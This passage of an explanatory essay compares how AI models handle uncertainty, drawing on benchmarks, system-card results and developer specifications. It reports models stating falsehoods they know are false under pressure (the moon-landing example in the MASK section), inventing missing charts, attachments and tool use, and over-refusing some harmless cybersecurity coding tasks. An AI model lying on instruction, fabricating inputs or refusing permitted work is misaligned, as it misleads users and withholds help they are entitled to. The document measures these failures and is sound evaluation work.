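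Training can also make a model more likely to guess. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports results on the public AA-Omniscience questions. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more wrong answers. Its net score was 57, slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

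So the extra wrong answers roughly cancelled out the extra correct ones. Mythos 5.1 was right about half the time on the questions it newly attempted, which is what we would expect if it had lowered its threshold for answering to around 50%. For a user with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the change made no difference. For users with a higher penalty, Mythos 5 was the better source of facts, even though Mythos 5.1 did better on most tests of ability.

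The same document describes false statements that don't come from gaps in knowledge, so teaching a model where its knowledge ends would not prevent them. In the MASK test, a user or the developer's instructions pressure the model to contradict something it believes. Mythos 5.1 did so more often than other recent Claude models. For example, it wrote that the moon landing was faked when instructed to, after noting in its reasoning that the claim was false and probably did little harm.

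### Images and files that are not there

AA-Omniscience doesn't cover the extrinsic boundary, but developers have run simple tests of it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported an experiment in which it removed all the charts from a standard set of questions about charts in scientific papers. Its earlier reasoning model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

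This is a large improvement, but on an easy version of the problem. When there is no image, a model only has to notice that its input contains only text. TUBench and ClueProbe both found that models decline more readily when a picture or video is unrelated to the question than when it is relevant but doesn't show enough to answer it. GPT-5 also did much worse when Madhusudhan and colleagues removed or corrupted the evidence for science questions, and the leading models in *Mirage* usually described missing images without expressing doubt. The wording of the questions probably matters a great deal, so OpenAI's 9% shouldn't be read as a general rate.

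Anthropic tests for a similar failure with text. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. In one, the user asks for a tool the model doesn't have, such as a web browser. In the other, the prompt refers to something missing from the conversation, such as an attachment the user forgot to include. The model passes if it points out what is missing and fails if it pretends to use the tool or invents the missing content.

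| Model | Honest about missing tools | Honest about missing context |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.8% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.5% | 91.8% |

Opus 4.7 scored 91.8%, which means it invented content in response to about 41 of the 500 prompts with missing context. The two-point difference between the models on these prompts could be chance. A third test, with questions that assume something false, was harder. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview rejected the false assumption 80.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 76.0%, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 56.7%.

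For later models, Anthropic also reports a broader audit. Two AI models act as investigators and put the tested model through scenarios based on about 2,100 short instructions. A scoring system then rates the conversations for dozens of behaviours, including *input hallucination*, which means inventing or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than previous models. The audit is closer to real use than a single question about a missing chart because it covers long conversations in which the model uses tools. However, the investigators do not systematically pair each missing file with the same task with the file present.

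### Over-refusal is a different measure

Without such pairs, a model could improve its score by questioning every attachment. The over-refusal measure in Anthropic's system cards would not catch this, because it tests for unnecessary safety refusals. The audit defines over-refusal as declining requests that are unlikely to cause harm, so a model could do well on the measure while often saying "I don't know" to questions it could answer.

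Hallucination and over-refusal don't have to change together. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported markedly less hallucination than in Sonnet 4.6, but more over-refusal on coding tasks related to cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 over-refused about as often as other recent models while inventing fewer inputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also found that the model rarely refused harmless requests. These results don't show how many correct answers the models withhold out of doubt.

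### What developers ask of an unsure model

OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents that describe how their models should behave. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told models to express uncertainty when a question goes beyond their knowledge or the available information. It also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident correct answer, a hedged correct answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

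Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also says an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe. The Model Spec ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one. But neither document sets a confidence threshold for answering, so the ranking doesn't settle whether a model that is 60% sure should answer.

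Both documents favour a middle course that AA-Omniscience doesn't reward. In one example from the grader's instructions, a model is asked which philosopher first proposed a certain thought experiment. It replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the grader has to mark the reply as not attempted, so it scores 0. The reply would presumably also have scored 0 if both names had been wrong. A user who could look up two names would find the reply that includes Ginet much more useful than one with two wrong names or a bare "I don't know".
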